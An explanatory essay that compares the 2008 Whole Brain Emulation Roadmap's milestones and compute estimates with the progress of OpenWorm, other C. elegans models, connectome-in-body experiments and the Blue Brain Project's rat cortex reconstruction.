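# Emulating small nervous systems: the 2008 Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap against OpenWorm and Blue Brain

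## What the 2008 roadmap expected of small nervous systems

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan a brain's structure in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model, and run the model so that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Much of the later discussion goes back to a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, held on 26 and 27 May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom published the workshop's report in 2008 as *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, and called it a first draft. It sets out what researchers would have to measure, build and compute to emulate a human brain, and in roughly what order, starting with small animals and normally with a worm.

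A neuron, or nerve cell, keeps a voltage across its membrane. Proteins in the membrane called ion channels open and close to let charged atoms through, which changes the voltage. Neurons signal to one another at synapses. At a chemical synapse, the sending cell releases a neurotransmitter, a substance that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to respond. At a gap junction, current flows directly from one cell into the next. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. Electrophysiology means both this electrical behaviour and its measurement. A connectome maps only which neurons connect to which, and through which synapses.

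Modellers often simulate a neuron with a compartment model, which divides the cell into pieces short enough that the voltage hardly varies within each one. The model treats each piece as an electrical circuit, with the membrane as a capacitor and the piece's own ion channels as variable resistors. Most of the roadmap's calculations are based on this kind of model.

### The worm and its map

One animal, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, already had a connectome when the workshop met. It is a transparent soil worm about a millimetre long. *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) describes its wiring, worked out from electron micrographs of slices about 50 nanometres thick. The hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and the paper reports about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscle.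 Some recent counts give 300 neurons, probably because they exclude a pair of cells called CAN. The *CANR* page from OpenWorm, a project to simulate the worm, lists one of these cells as having no synapses.

*C. elegans* is eutelic: all adults of the same sex have the same fixed number of cells. The researchers who mapped its nervous system relied on this, because no single animal provided the whole map. They combined four partial series of slices, one of them from a male, by matching them where they overlapped. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes how they first wrote tracing software for a room-sized computer with 64 kilobytes of memory. It never worked well enough, so they traced the neurons by hand, with coloured pens, across thousands of large prints, and the job took 15 years.

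### What would count as an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where one machine emulates another by reproducing its low-level workings. A brain emulation behaves like the brain because it reproduces the brain's internal causal dynamics at some chosen level of detail. A simulation reproduces only some of a system's properties, such as its outward behaviour. For example, a program that bends a drawing of a worm into a travelling sine wave simulates crawling, whereas an emulated worm would crawl because its model neurons drove its model muscles as the real ones do.

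The roadmap also defines simulation and emulation formally. A system has a state x that evolves as x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X and rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs yield the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A brain model would fail this test if it were applied strictly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and two copies with slightly different starting states will then diverge. The roadmap therefore suggests a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only stay below the noise already present in the brain. Under either standard, showing that a model emulates a worm requires comparing its internal workings with the animal's, as well as its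 behaviour.

The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap defines success in numbered levels. At level 1, researchers have a parts list (every object of a given size, with its properties and interactions) and a complete three-dimensional scan. At level 2, they have combined these into a database of the brain. Neither level counts as an emulation. A level 3 model produces a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as a sleeping or a waking state. A level 4 model has the species' full range of behaviour and learning. A level 5 model is recognisably one individual, because its activity resembles that of the scanned brain more than that of any other. The roadmap mostly leaves aside a sixth level, which covers social roles, consciousness and personal identity. The 1986 connectome supplies part of levels 1 and 2, since it includes the wiring but not the electrical properties.

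The report has a second numbered scale, for how detailed a model is. It runs from 1, abstract modules of information processing, to 11, quantum interactions. Detail level 4 is a network of simplified spiking neurons. Detail level 5, labelled "electrophysiology", adds ion channels, currents and voltages, and in practice means compartment models. Detail level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought a level between 4 and 6 would be enough. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two suspected that early emulations would have to include the states or locations of proteins.

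Whether any of these levels suffices depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation. They assumed that there is some scale below which the details stop mattering for what happens above it, much as the physics of a transistor stops mattering to someone who knows which bits it stores. If brains have no such cut-off, they wrote, whole brain emulation is infeasible. They also assumed that:

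- brain activity is computable, at least in every respect that affects behaviour;
- scientists can understand the components at the chosen level well enough to model them accurately;
- a computer that someone could actually build can run the result;
- only the brain and some parts of the body need modelling.

The Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap also relied heavily on the hypothesis that emulating a brain would not require understanding how the brain as a whole produces behaviour. A database of low-level facts, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough for the behaviour to emerge.

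### The milestones

The plan has two phases. In the first, researchers develop scanning, image interpretation and modelling, and find out what level of detail a brain requires. The second begins when they have an automated pipeline that takes in a piece of tissue and delivers a simulation of that particular tissue without much human help. Only then, on this plan, do the first emulations become possible. From there the work is mostly a matter of scaling up. The main milestones for nervous systems come in this order:

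1. **Complete inventory.** A database of everything in a neural system at some resolution. The example is *C. elegans*, and the authors asked for the electrophysiology of its cells and synapses as well as their connections.
2. **Eutelic organism emulation.** A complete emulation of *C. elegans*, or of another animal with a fixed nervous system, from pipeline scans.
3. **Invertebrate emulation.** A snail or an insect, with learning. If the experimenters had trained the animal before scanning it, they could check whether the emulation remembered.
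4. **Small mammal emulation.** A mouse or a rat.
5. **Large mammal emulation.** This would show how well individuality, memory and skills survive the process, and would let researchers look into safety.
6. **Human emulation.**

The roadmap gives no date for any of these milestones, including the worm. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed that the first emulated organism might be a more complex invertebrate than the worm, and elsewhere they named freshwater snails and fruit flies as promising candidates.

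The roadmap also listed an easier goal, an "organism simulation", which would join neural control, a body and an environment using general data about a species. It said explicitly that this would not be a true emulation, because it would not derive from any individual. This distinction is less clear for a worm, since the existing map already mixes several animals. The roadmap also said that early emulations might pool data from several individuals if the same neurons are identifiable in every member of the species.

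### Why small animals looked feasible

In the roadmap's closing discussion, Sandberg and Bostrom were confident about small animals. They saw no "obstacles to attempting to emulate an invertebrate organism today". They were claiming only that an attempt was possible, since in the next sentence they admitted to being largely ignorant of the networks in even modestly complex brains. But they meant the statement as encouragement, and their computing estimates were encouraging too.

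Those estimates start from the human brain. For each level of detail, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of things to update by the computation each one requires, then estimated when a million dollars would buy a computer fast enough to do this in real time. For smaller brains they moved the date earlier, by 51 or 30 years for a honey bee (950,000 neurons) and by 61 or 36 years for the sea slug *Aplysia* (20,000 neurons). In each cell of the table, the first year follows the price trend for ordinary computers and the second the trend for supercomputers. The human years are Sandberg and Bostrom's, and the animal years are calculated from them by subtraction.

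| Level of detail | Operations per second (human) | Human | Honey bee | *Aplysia* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, spiking network | 10^18 | 2042 / 2019 | 1991 / 1989 | 1981 / 1983 |
| 5, electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2068 / 2033 | 2017 / 2003 | 2007 / 1997 |
| 6, small molecules | 10^25 | 2087 / 2044 | 2036 / 2014 | 2026 / 2008 |

The roadmap therefore says that bee and *Aplysia* emulations already appeared feasible "at a fairly high scale", which seems to mean a fairly coarse level of detail. But the bee's 51-year head start over the human looks too large. At the ordinary-computer trend, 51 years is a factor of about 10^8. Since the roadmap scaled by number of synapses, this implies that a bee has some ten synapses per neuron, against ten thousand in a human. With a thousand per neuron, level 5 would be delayed to about 2030 or 2010, and the claim would hold for spiking networks but not for compartment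 models.

These dates are for hardware and assume that everything else is ready. The same is true of the report's best-known forecast, that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiological models are enough, with simple mammals one to two decades earlier. The human date is 2033 on the supercomputer trend and 2068 on the ordinary-computer trend, though a billion-dollar project would bring the latter forward to 2049.

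The 2008 roadmap concluded that simulating the body was not a major bottleneck, because an early emulation needs only a body that supplies enough of the right signals for the brain model to function. For the worm, it cited a 2005 model that treated the body as a chain of rigid links, with a simulated motor network moving the joints. Simplified fluid mechanics, perhaps with some chemical gradients for the worm to steer by, might be enough to simulate its surroundings.

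What, then, would slow things down? For large-scale simulations, Sandberg and Bostrom thought the likeliest brakes were raw computing power and the funding for big automated scanning facilities. Neither applied to the worm. Its scan dated from 1986, and their own figures settle the question of computing power. At detail level 5 they allowed 10^4 compartments per neuron, about a thousand operations to update a compartment, and 10^4 updates a second, which makes 10^7 operations per compartment per second. So the worm needs

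302 neurons × 10^4 compartments × 10^7 operations per second ≈ 3 × 10^13 operations per second.

The fastest supercomputer of 2008, Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory, managed 1.7 petaflops, or 1.7 × 10^15 operations per second. The worm would have taken up some 2% of it. (An appendix to the report has Roadrunner at 1.026 petaflops, which makes it 3%.)

Even this estimate is far too high, because it assumes 10^4 compartments per neuron. That number suits a human cell with thousands of synapses spread over a branching tree, but White and colleagues found that the worm's neurons have few branches, if any. The roadmap's rule of thumb for heavily branched cells is one compartment every 10 micrometres or less. At 10-micrometre spacing, a neuron running the full length of the worm would have about a hundred compartments. Another rule in the roadmap is roughly one compartment per synapse.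 The worm has about 7,600 chemical synapses, gap junctions and muscle junctions in total, so this rule gives about 7,600 compartments instead of the three million assumed above. With that many, the worm needs less than 10^11 operations per second. At $48 per gigaflop, the price the roadmap gives for a 2007 "personal supercomputer", the hardware would have cost under $4,000.

Computing power was never the obstacle to emulating the worm. The Blue Brain Project, which the roadmap describes as modelling a column of mammalian cortex in biological detail, was already working with about 10,000 complex neurons, some thirty times as many as the worm has. If the bottleneck was scanning, interpretation or neural modelling instead, Sandberg and Bostrom thought progress might come as a surprise, because once someone solved the problem, small projects with modest computers could move quickly from simple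 animals to complex ones.

### The warnings

In the same report, Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the worm's wiring had been fully mapped but "we still lack detailed electrophysiology", probably because its neurons are so small and hard to investigate. White and colleagues had written in 1986 that the animal's size ruled such studies out, and they used what they could of the findings from *Ascaris*, a parasitic worm a hundred times longer with strikingly similar motor neurons. By the roadmap's definition, *C. elegans* had therefore not reached the complete inventory, the milestone before its emulation.

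A pipeline that works from dead, sliced tissue largely depends on reading neurons' electrical properties from the scan instead of measuring them with electrodes. The roadmap called estimating a model's parameters from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue" in interpreting a scan. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still describes inferring function from structure as unsolved. The number of unknowns may partly explain the difficulty. One database of cortical neurons that the roadmap cites holds 135 electrophysiological, 234 geometric and 51 genetic parameters for neurons, and synapses have their own list.

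The alternative is to fit a model to recordings, but the roadmap reports a difficulty there too. A 2006 study by Achard and De Schutter found that quite different sets of ion-channel conductances can produce the same activity in a model neuron. The exact values still matter, because the sets that work occupy narrow, fairly isolated regions of the possible values. A model neuron may therefore behave incorrectly even when every conductance is roughly right.

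The roadmap's most concrete warning concerns silent synapses. Their receiving side lacks AMPA receptors, so they pass on no ordinary signal until stimulation switches them on. In electron micrographs they look the same as active synapses, which suggested to Sandberg and Bostrom that one cannot, in general, infer function from such images. They proposed detecting the receptors directly with array tomography, which combines chemical stains with structural imaging.

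The 2008 roadmap was less consistent about chemical signals that travel outside synapses. Its text called it "probably crucial" to model all the interactions of neuromodulators, the substances that alter how neurons respond, and a sizeable challenge to do so quantitatively. Its summary table rated undiscovered neuromodulators as very likely to be necessary but only a "minor" problem to implement. Both may be true if the effects are hard to measure but easy to code. White and colleagues, who mapped the worm's nervous system, had raised the matter long before. They thought it unlikely that their wiring diagram would exactly match the functional connections between neurons, and the first reason they gave was evidence that some peptide transmitters act over a considerable range, at places where a micrograph shows no synapse.

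## OpenWorm and the attempts to simulate C. elegans

Several groups set out to model the whole worm before the 2008 roadmap appeared. In the late 1990s, the NemaSys project at the University of Oregon planned a model with a body, every neuron and synapse, and a full set of senses, but its researchers published papers on only parts of it. A group in Tokyo released an initial report on its "Perfect C. elegans Project" in 1998 and apparently nothing after that. The Virtual C. elegans project at Hiroshima University got further, around 2004, with a simulated worm that backed away from a poke on the head. The Hiroshima researchers did not know the strengths of the connections between neurons, so they used a machine learning algorithm to find strengths that produced the right movement. Jeff Kaufman (2011), in *Whole Brain Emulation and Nematodes*, a blog post reviewing these projects, called that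 step "kind of cheating". Many sets of strengths could presumably produce the same reflex, so there was no particular reason to expect the algorithm to find the worm's own.

### How OpenWorm began

On 1 January 2010 Giovanni Idili, a software engineer, tweeted a New Year's resolution to "simulate the whole C.Elegans brain". He addressed it to the Whole Brain Catalog, a project that collected data on mouse brains, and it reached Stephen Larson, a neuroscience PhD student in San Diego. A year later Larson put out a call for volunteers. Idili answered it and brought in another software engineer, Matteo Cantarelli, and during a Skype call the three agreed to start OpenWorm. According to OpenWorm's history page, Idili came across an existing worm simulation the same month. Its makers, Andrey Palyanov and Sergey Khayrulin of a Russian informatics institute, immediately agreed to join.

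Volunteers did most of the work on OpenWorm. Sarma, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *OpenWorm*, reported that the project had more than 90 contributors in 16 countries, many of them professional software engineers, and no central source of funding. A Kickstarter campaign in 2014 raised $121,000.

*The OpenWorm Project* (2015) sets out two long-term goals for the project, behaviour "statistically indistinguishable from recordings of real worms" in the same conditions and a faithful biological model of the animal. Meeting only the first would give a very good simulation but not an emulation, which needs both. In the project's first overview paper, Szigeti and colleagues (2014) had the more modest aim of a general framework in which researchers could build a family of worm models, each suited to a different question.

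### From connectome to crawling body

OpenWorm's model is a chain of programs, each passing its output to the next. The chain starts with two collections of data, one on anatomy, including the connectome, and one on ion channels. To model a channel, researchers need to know how the current through it changes with voltage. They usually measure this by patch clamping, sealing a fine glass electrode onto a cell. Sarma and colleagues found that such recordings existed for only a small minority of the worm's channels.

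For the rest, they used measurements of related channels in other species. Contributors digitised published plots of the currents, then used search algorithms to find model parameters that reproduced the curves, a process called parameter fitting. Using other species' data had some basis, because most of the worm's channels have close relatives in vertebrates. But related channels can differ in behaviour, and the 2008 roadmap had already reported that a model neuron can behave incorrectly even when every conductance is roughly right.

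The next program, c302, turns the data into equations for the nervous system. *c302* (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018) describes four levels of detail, from neurons that add up their inputs and fire when the total crosses a threshold to compartment models with ion channels. At every level, all the neurons shared one set of cell parameters and all the muscles shared another, so a touch-sensing neuron had the same electrical properties as one that drives a muscle.

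The synapses were guesswork too. As a first approximation, c302 treats a synapse as inhibitory if the sending neuron releases the neurotransmitter GABA, and as excitatory otherwise. Its default strength is

strength = baseline conductance × number of connections between the two cells.

In one example network, the baseline conductance is 0.01 nanosiemens per connection, so a pair of neurons with 13 connections gets 0.13 nanosiemens. The number of connections comes from the connectome, but nobody had measured whether 13 connections have 13 times the effect of one.

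Gleeson and colleagues tested the program on forward crawling, with 39 neurons and the muscles of the body wall. In five seconds of simulated time, waves of muscle activity travelled from head to tail, as they do in a living worm. The modellers had supplied a good deal of this themselves:

- They gave every synapse the same strength and assumed which ones were inhibitory.
- They injected regular pulses of current into the head muscles and the first motor neurons, to stand in for a rhythm generator they had not modelled.
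- They added an excitatory link between neighbouring motor neurons, to imitate the stretch sensing that passes a bend along a real worm's body.

So the rhythm came from outside the network, and Gleeson and colleagues added a mechanism to help carry it along the body. They said their assumptions needed experimental testing, and they presented the simulation as a demonstration of the software. The simulation is weak evidence that the worm's wiring generates crawling.

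After simulating the neurons, the model computes each muscle cell's voltage and uses it to calculate the cell's calcium level, which sets how hard the muscle contracts. Sibernetic, the body simulator, represents the worm and the fluid around it as a large number of particles and calculates how they push on one another. This produces a moving outline that researchers can compare with videos of real worms.

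In the combined version of 2018, the neurons drove the muscles and the muscles bent the body, but nothing that happened to the body reached the neurons. Sarma and colleagues also set the neurons' voltages by hand. They hoped next to reproduce tap withdrawal, in which a worm backs away when someone taps its dish, and acknowledged that this would require closing the loop between sensation and movement. They called the level of detail so far "inadequate for biological research".

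### OpenWorm in 2025 and 2026

Eight years later the model had much the same limits. According to OpenWorm's plan of 19 February 2026, the working model has 302 identical neurons, 95 muscles and a body of about 100,000 particles, and signals still run only from the neurons to the body. The neurons have four generic kinds of ion channel, whose properties come from recordings of muscle. Zanichelli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the model could demonstrate basic locomotion, but that learning and steering by chemicals or temperature were still future goals.

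OpenWorm reports that the simulated worm's speed, body curvature and wave frequency are within 15% of a normal worm's. These figures are hard to assess because the standard run lasts 15 milliseconds, whereas a crawling worm takes a second or more to complete one wave, and OpenWorm says its automatic tool for comparing movement is broken. The figures may come from a longer run, since OpenWorm's news page shows a film of five simulated seconds.

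The same plan proposes fixing the model by replacing its identical neurons with 128 distinct classes. OpenWorm would estimate each class's ion channels from the genes it expresses, and calibrate the estimates with electrical recordings from about 20 neurons. It would then add neuropeptides, signalling molecules that can act on distant neurons without a synapse, and let the body's sensations reach the nervous system. OpenWorm's target for that last stage was December 2026. All of this depends on an earlier round of software repairs, which OpenWorm estimated would take about 133 hours in total. In February, none of the five repair tasks had a named person in charge.

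OpenWorm currently tests its model only by its movement, but it plans to test the model's internal activity too, which bears directly on whether the model could ever count as an emulation. The project intends to compare this activity with measurements of how signals spread through the living worm's nervous system, and to reject software changes that bring the correlation below 0.5.

### Forecasts of an uploaded worm

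Much of the argument over the prospects for simulating the worm goes back to a 2011 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum. Kaufman asked why nobody had uploaded a worm in the 25 years since its connectome appeared. Larson replied with an account of OpenWorm. David Dalrymple, who was starting a rival project, later known as Nemaload, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also replied.

Dalrymple thought the connectome was of little help, comparing it to a circuit diagram with all the component symbols removed and only the wires left. He planned to measure the living animal instead, using optogenetics, in which researchers genetically modify neurons to produce light-sensitive proteins and then switch chosen neurons on or off with light. An automated system would perturb individual neurons thousands of times, record how the others responded, and use a statistical model to select the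 next neuron to perturb. He expected to finish in two or three years.

Another user asked Dalrymple for predictions to register on PredictionBook, a forecasting site. He gave a 76% chance that "a complete functional simulation of the C. elegans nervous system" would exist on 8 June 2014, and a 99.8% chance that it would exist on 1 January 2020. A commenter objected that the remaining 0.2% hardly left room for a disaster that stopped the research, let alone for ordinary delays. Dalrymple then assigned 0.04% to an event that disrupted neuroscience and 0.16% to the worm being so hard to simulate that it took eight years. He readily agreed that he was probably committing the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, and added that knowing about it did not make it go away.

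He did not define "complete" or "functional", and said he would judge the result by whether it felt satisfying. But no model that existed in 2014 or 2020 was close to being either. A later commenter reported that both forecasts had been judged wrong on PredictionBook. According to a 2025 essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, by a researcher who is trying to simulate the worm, Dalrymple abandoned Nemaload in 2012. According to OpenWorm's history, the project ran until October 2013.

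Kaufman was the pessimist in this discussion. He concluded on LessWrong that human emulation was "probably hundreds of years" away, and in his blog post he showed how he got there. People had spent about 15 years trying to simulate the worm, and he guessed that they would need another ten. A human seemed to him to require perhaps 100 times as much discovery and innovation, but success with the worm might attract enough people to speed the work up tenfold:

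(100 / 10) × (15 + 10) = 250 years.

Kaufman stressed that the uncertainties were huge, though he did not expect anyone to be uploaded this century. The factor of 100 is an intuition, and the whole estimate depends on it. One commenter cited the Human Genome Project, where most of the effort seemed to go into developing the right methods and progress was fast after that. Kaufman answered that methods developed for the worm would transfer badly, because it is transparent, thin enough for chemicals to reach every cell at once, and learns little. Even Kaufman was too optimistic about the worm, since his ten-year estimate ran out in 2021.

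In a 2014 follow-up, Kaufman proposed a test for a real upload. Experimenters would train two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, then scan and simulate both groups. If each simulated worm responded as its original had learned to, that would be good progress. He also wanted the simulated worms to be able to learn. Researchers could not run this test on any model of the time, because none took its connection strengths from an individual worm or let them change.

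Larson told CNN in 2015 that OpenWorm was only 20 to 30 percent of the way to its goal. In 2021, the LessWrong post *Whole Brain Emulation: No Progress on C. elegans After 10 Years* quoted all these statements and repeated Kaufman's pessimistic conclusion. Several of the people involved replied, including Dalrymple, and the post's author added their main explanation, that hardly anyone had funded the work.

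### Money and measuring tools

Dalrymple had written elsewhere that with a million dollars of seed money he would not have had to cancel his project when he did. Larson had also complained about funding in the original discussion. Kaufman had asked Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on brain scanning, for his opinion. Hayworth passed on advice from David Hall, who had helped collect the worm's connectome data, that nobody should spend time simulating the worm from existing data because so little was known about how its neurons and synapses function. Researchers did not know whether many of the synapses were excitatory or inhibitory. Larson replied that methods for finding out already existed, but that government agencies had little interest in funding their use on the worm. He also thought that building a simulation first would show which measurements were missing.

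Both were partly right. Building OpenWorm showed which measurements were missing, above all the ion channel recordings. But a volunteer software project could not make those recordings, and the model progressed roughly as far as Hall's advice implied it would.

The tools were also immature. Patch clamping can record about three neurons at a time, according to the *Asterisk* essay. The practical way to record many at once is calcium imaging, which uses a fluorescent protein that brightens as calcium enters an active cell. Much better versions of these proteins arrived only between 2013 and 2015. Researchers first used optogenetics in the worm in 2005, but Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the animal's constant bending made it difficult to track individual neurons. They also blame the lack of a single organisation responsible for combining recording, perturbation, wiring and modelling.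 In 2025 there was still no such organisation dedicated to the worm.

This seems a fair account of why nobody collected the data. Because researchers never really carried out the experiment Dalrymple had in mind, the failure to simulate the worm is weaker evidence against brain emulation in general than Kaufman took it to be. The experiment might still have failed. A million dollars in 2011 would have paid for an attempt with poor indicators, and nobody knew then which of the worm's properties a model has to include.

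### Newer worm models

The strongest recent result that Zanichelli and colleagues describe is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It reproduces basic sensory integration and a realistic zigzag movement. Zanichelli and colleagues call these "important initial successes", although two behaviours are a small part of what a worm does. BAAIWorm also has detailed ion channel models, which OpenWorm plans to reuse, and this puts it ahead of OpenWorm, whose neurons are identical. Zanichelli and colleagues write that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation and that all are badly short of data.

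In 2024, Simeon and colleagues left out biophysics and trained artificial neural networks to predict neural activity from pooled calcium recordings of 284 worms. They used the first half of each recording for training and the second half for testing. The predictions remained accurate for up to about 20 seconds. For one type of network, each doubling of the training data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. The networks simulate neural activity without a body or senses, and their internal parts do not correspond to the worm's channels or synapses. They are still quite useful as a benchmark for more mechanistic models.

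Other groups are building tools to combine the two approaches. *CeDNe* (Moza and Zhang, 2025) presents software that brings the worm's wiring, gene expression and recorded activity into one framework and fits network models to them.

### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

In 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly's brain, and released a video of the brain controlling a virtual fly. Two weeks later, Brunton and colleagues (2026) published a rebuttal, *The digital sphinx*, in which they connected the *C. elegans* connectome to a virtual fly's body and showed that the combined model could walk.

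Their model has three parts. The first is a network of the worm's neurons, whose connections stay fixed. The second is a detailed model of a fly's body in a physics simulator. The third is a set of artificial neural networks that convert the fly's sensations into input for the worm's neurons, and the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. Brunton's team trained only these connecting networks, using deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards the model for moving more like a real fly.

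A worm has no legs, so its wiring cannot contain instructions for coordinating six of them. The trained networks must have supplied that coordination. Realistic walking is therefore poor evidence for the brain model in a system of this kind, since the system can walk realistically even when the brain model is known to be wrong. The Hiroshima worm model had the same weakness on a small scale, because an algorithm had adjusted it until it made the right movement.

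Eon built its fly from a fly connectome, part of a model of the fly's visual system and an existing body model, and used deep reinforcement learning to join them. It had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell how much the connectome contributed to the fly's behaviour. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that any random network connected in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and one of Zanichelli's co-authors on the 2025 report, conceded that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

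The journal eLife published the sphinx paper together with three reviews. The reviewers liked the idea but found the methods thinly described and the main claim untested. Brunton and colleagues had claimed that a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's connectome. One reviewer suggested testing this by replacing the worm's network with a random one, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system whose state changes over time. Another asked how well the result would hold if the parameters and wiring were changed. The published version is the unrevised preprint, so it includes none of these controls.

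The missing controls matter because the worm's network may have contributed something. Two of the reviewers noted that crawling, like walking, is rhythmic. The trained networks could have picked up a real rhythm from the worm's circuits and passed it on to the legs. If so, the model would be less meaningless than Brunton's team thought. The worm's network might have been much harder to train for a task such as visual navigation.

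*Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. In reservoir computing, a fixed network turns its input into complicated activity, and training changes only a small read-out that interprets this activity. Nichele used worm connectomes as the fixed network and compared them with randomised networks of equal size on benchmark tasks. The randomised networks often did better, though the results depended heavily on the set-up. None of the tasks involved walking in a fly's body, but the results support Brunton's guess that the worm's particular wiring was not essential.

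One reviewer also asked how anyone would have spotted the problem if the sphinx had contained a fly's brain and sensible sensory connections. Brunton and colleagues knew in advance that their model was wrong, and most modellers will not have that advantage. Random and shuffled controls would help, as would checking the model's internal activity against recordings. Kaufman's test would be harder for a wrong model to pass than a test of walking, provided the modellers did not fit the model to the trained worms' responses. A network that has learned only to move like a typical animal contains no information about what one particular worm was taught.

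## The Blue Brain Project and the Human Brain Project

The best-funded attempts to simulate a brain in biological detail started with mammals rather than the worm. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), founded the Blue Brain Project in 2005 with money from the Swiss federal government. He began with the mammalian cortex, the layered sheet on the outside of the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom report that by 2008 the project's model of a cortical column, a narrow cylinder of tissue running through all the layers, had 10^8 synapses linking about 10,000 neurons and ran on a supercomputer with 8,000 processors.

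On 22 July 2009 Markram told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that he was going to simulate the human brain. Orbiter (2019) quotes him as saying "We can do it within 10 years", while Fildes's BBC report from the conference, *Artificial brain '10 years away'*, has "we can do it in 10 years". He promised that if it worked, he would send a hologram to talk to the audience. His deadline was therefore 2019, 14 years before the roadmap's earliest date for an affordable computer that could run a human brain at this level of detail. Orbiter noted on the tenth anniversary that he had not succeeded.

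### How the 2015 reconstruction was made

Blue Brain's best-known result is a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, from the area that handles touch on the hind limb. Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, gave it about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. They had no wiring diagram of such a piece of tissue, so they generated one from samples:

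1. They recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in brain slices from two-week-old rats and stained them. Only 2,052 came out clearly enough for experts to sort by shape, and the team traced 1,009 of these in three dimensions. Together with reports in the literature, this gave 55 types. Software regrew the branches that slicing had cut off, then made extra copies of the cells with slightly different branch angles and lengths.
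2. They counted cells in real tissue to find out how many neurons each layer holds, and took the proportions of the types from their sample. A program placed neurons at random within the right layer and gave each one a shape that suited its position.
3. The program then found every place where an axon, a neuron's outgoing branch, came close enough to touch another neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive signals. There were about 638 million such places, far too many for all of them to be synapses. The program discarded contacts until the spacing of synapses along the axons, and the number of synapses between connected cells, agreed with measurements. About one contact in 17 survived.
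4. The team injected current into more than 3,900 real neurons and sorted them by how they fired. Combining these electrical types with the shapes gave 207 kinds of neuron. For each kind they built a compartment model with up to 13 classes of ion channel, and a search algorithm adjusted the density of each channel until the model fired like the recorded cells. They copied the results to other neurons of the same type and kept the roughly 40% of models that also responded correctly to a separate set of stimuli.
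5. Finally, they gave the synapses strengths. The model has 1,941 kinds of connection between cell types, and for the vast majority nobody had measured the strength. The team filled the gaps with averages over broad classes, such as all connections from excitatory to inhibitory cells.

Assembling the data exposed some errors in it. Earlier studies had counted 40,000 to 80,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, too few to account for the known number of synapses. The team counted about 109,000. The published synaptic strengths also produced responses that were too weak, so Markram and colleagues raised the strengths, about threefold for excitatory synapses and twofold for inhibitory ones, until the responses matched recordings. Their claim of results "without parameter tuning" can therefore only refer to the later tests on the whole network.

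### What the model reproduced

Those later tests went fairly well. Under typical slice-experiment conditions, the simulated tissue produced bursts of activity about once a second, as real slices do. When the team lowered the calcium in the simulated fluid around the cells, which makes synapses release less neurotransmitter, the bursts gave way to irregular firing. The team then lowered the calcium in real slices and saw the same change, which is good evidence because the simulation came first.

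Markram and colleagues also compared the model with several published experiments on live animals, without adjusting it to fit any of them. It roughly reproduced how different cell types respond when an experimenter flicks a rat's whisker, although fewer cells reduced their firing than in real animals. As in live animals, some groups of three neurons in the model fired in precisely repeated sequences. The model also had some neurons whose firing followed the activity of the whole population and others whose firing did not.

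All these comparisons used a calcium level, typically 1.25 millimolar, close to the point where bursts give way to irregular firing. The paper cites measurements of 0.9 to 1.1 in live animals, rising to 1.2 or 1.3 as they fall asleep. At 1.0, the three-neuron sequences disappeared from the model. The agreement therefore depends partly on the choice of calcium level, though the rats in the whisker experiment were anaesthetised and their calcium may have been closer to the higher level.

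The model also lacked most of its normal input. By the team's estimate, 80% of the synapses in this piece of cortex belong to fibres from elsewhere. The simulation included a small share of these, from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. The team injected a steady current to keep the neurons close to firing. They also left out gap junctions, neuromodulation and plasticity (the changes in synapses that underlie learning). A model without plasticity cannot reach the roadmap's fourth level of success, which requires the species' full range of learning.

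### An average instead of an individual

The reconstruction combines cell shapes, cell counts and synaptic strengths from many animals rather than copying a particular rat. The team placed each neuron at random, and its position determined which others it touched. They ran the process 42 times, using measurements from five animals and their average, and got 42 different circuits with similar statistics. Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes the project's later models of mouse tissue as averages and "not exact digital twins of a specific brain".

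Combining data from several animals did less harm to the worm's connectome, because each neuron in one worm has a counterpart in every other. Neurons in a rat's cortex have no such counterparts. The roadmap's formal test of emulation also cannot be applied to Blue Brain's model, because there is no original to compare it with. A statistical model might still reach the roadmap's third level, the basic brain activity of a species, if someone extended it to a whole brain. It could not reach the fifth, a recognisable individual, because whatever a rat has learned presumably lies in the particular connections that the method generates at random. Sandberg and Bostrom had noted in 2008 that large simulations did not use scanned data and drew their neurons' individual differences from random distributions. Blue Brain still did this, though with much better distributions.

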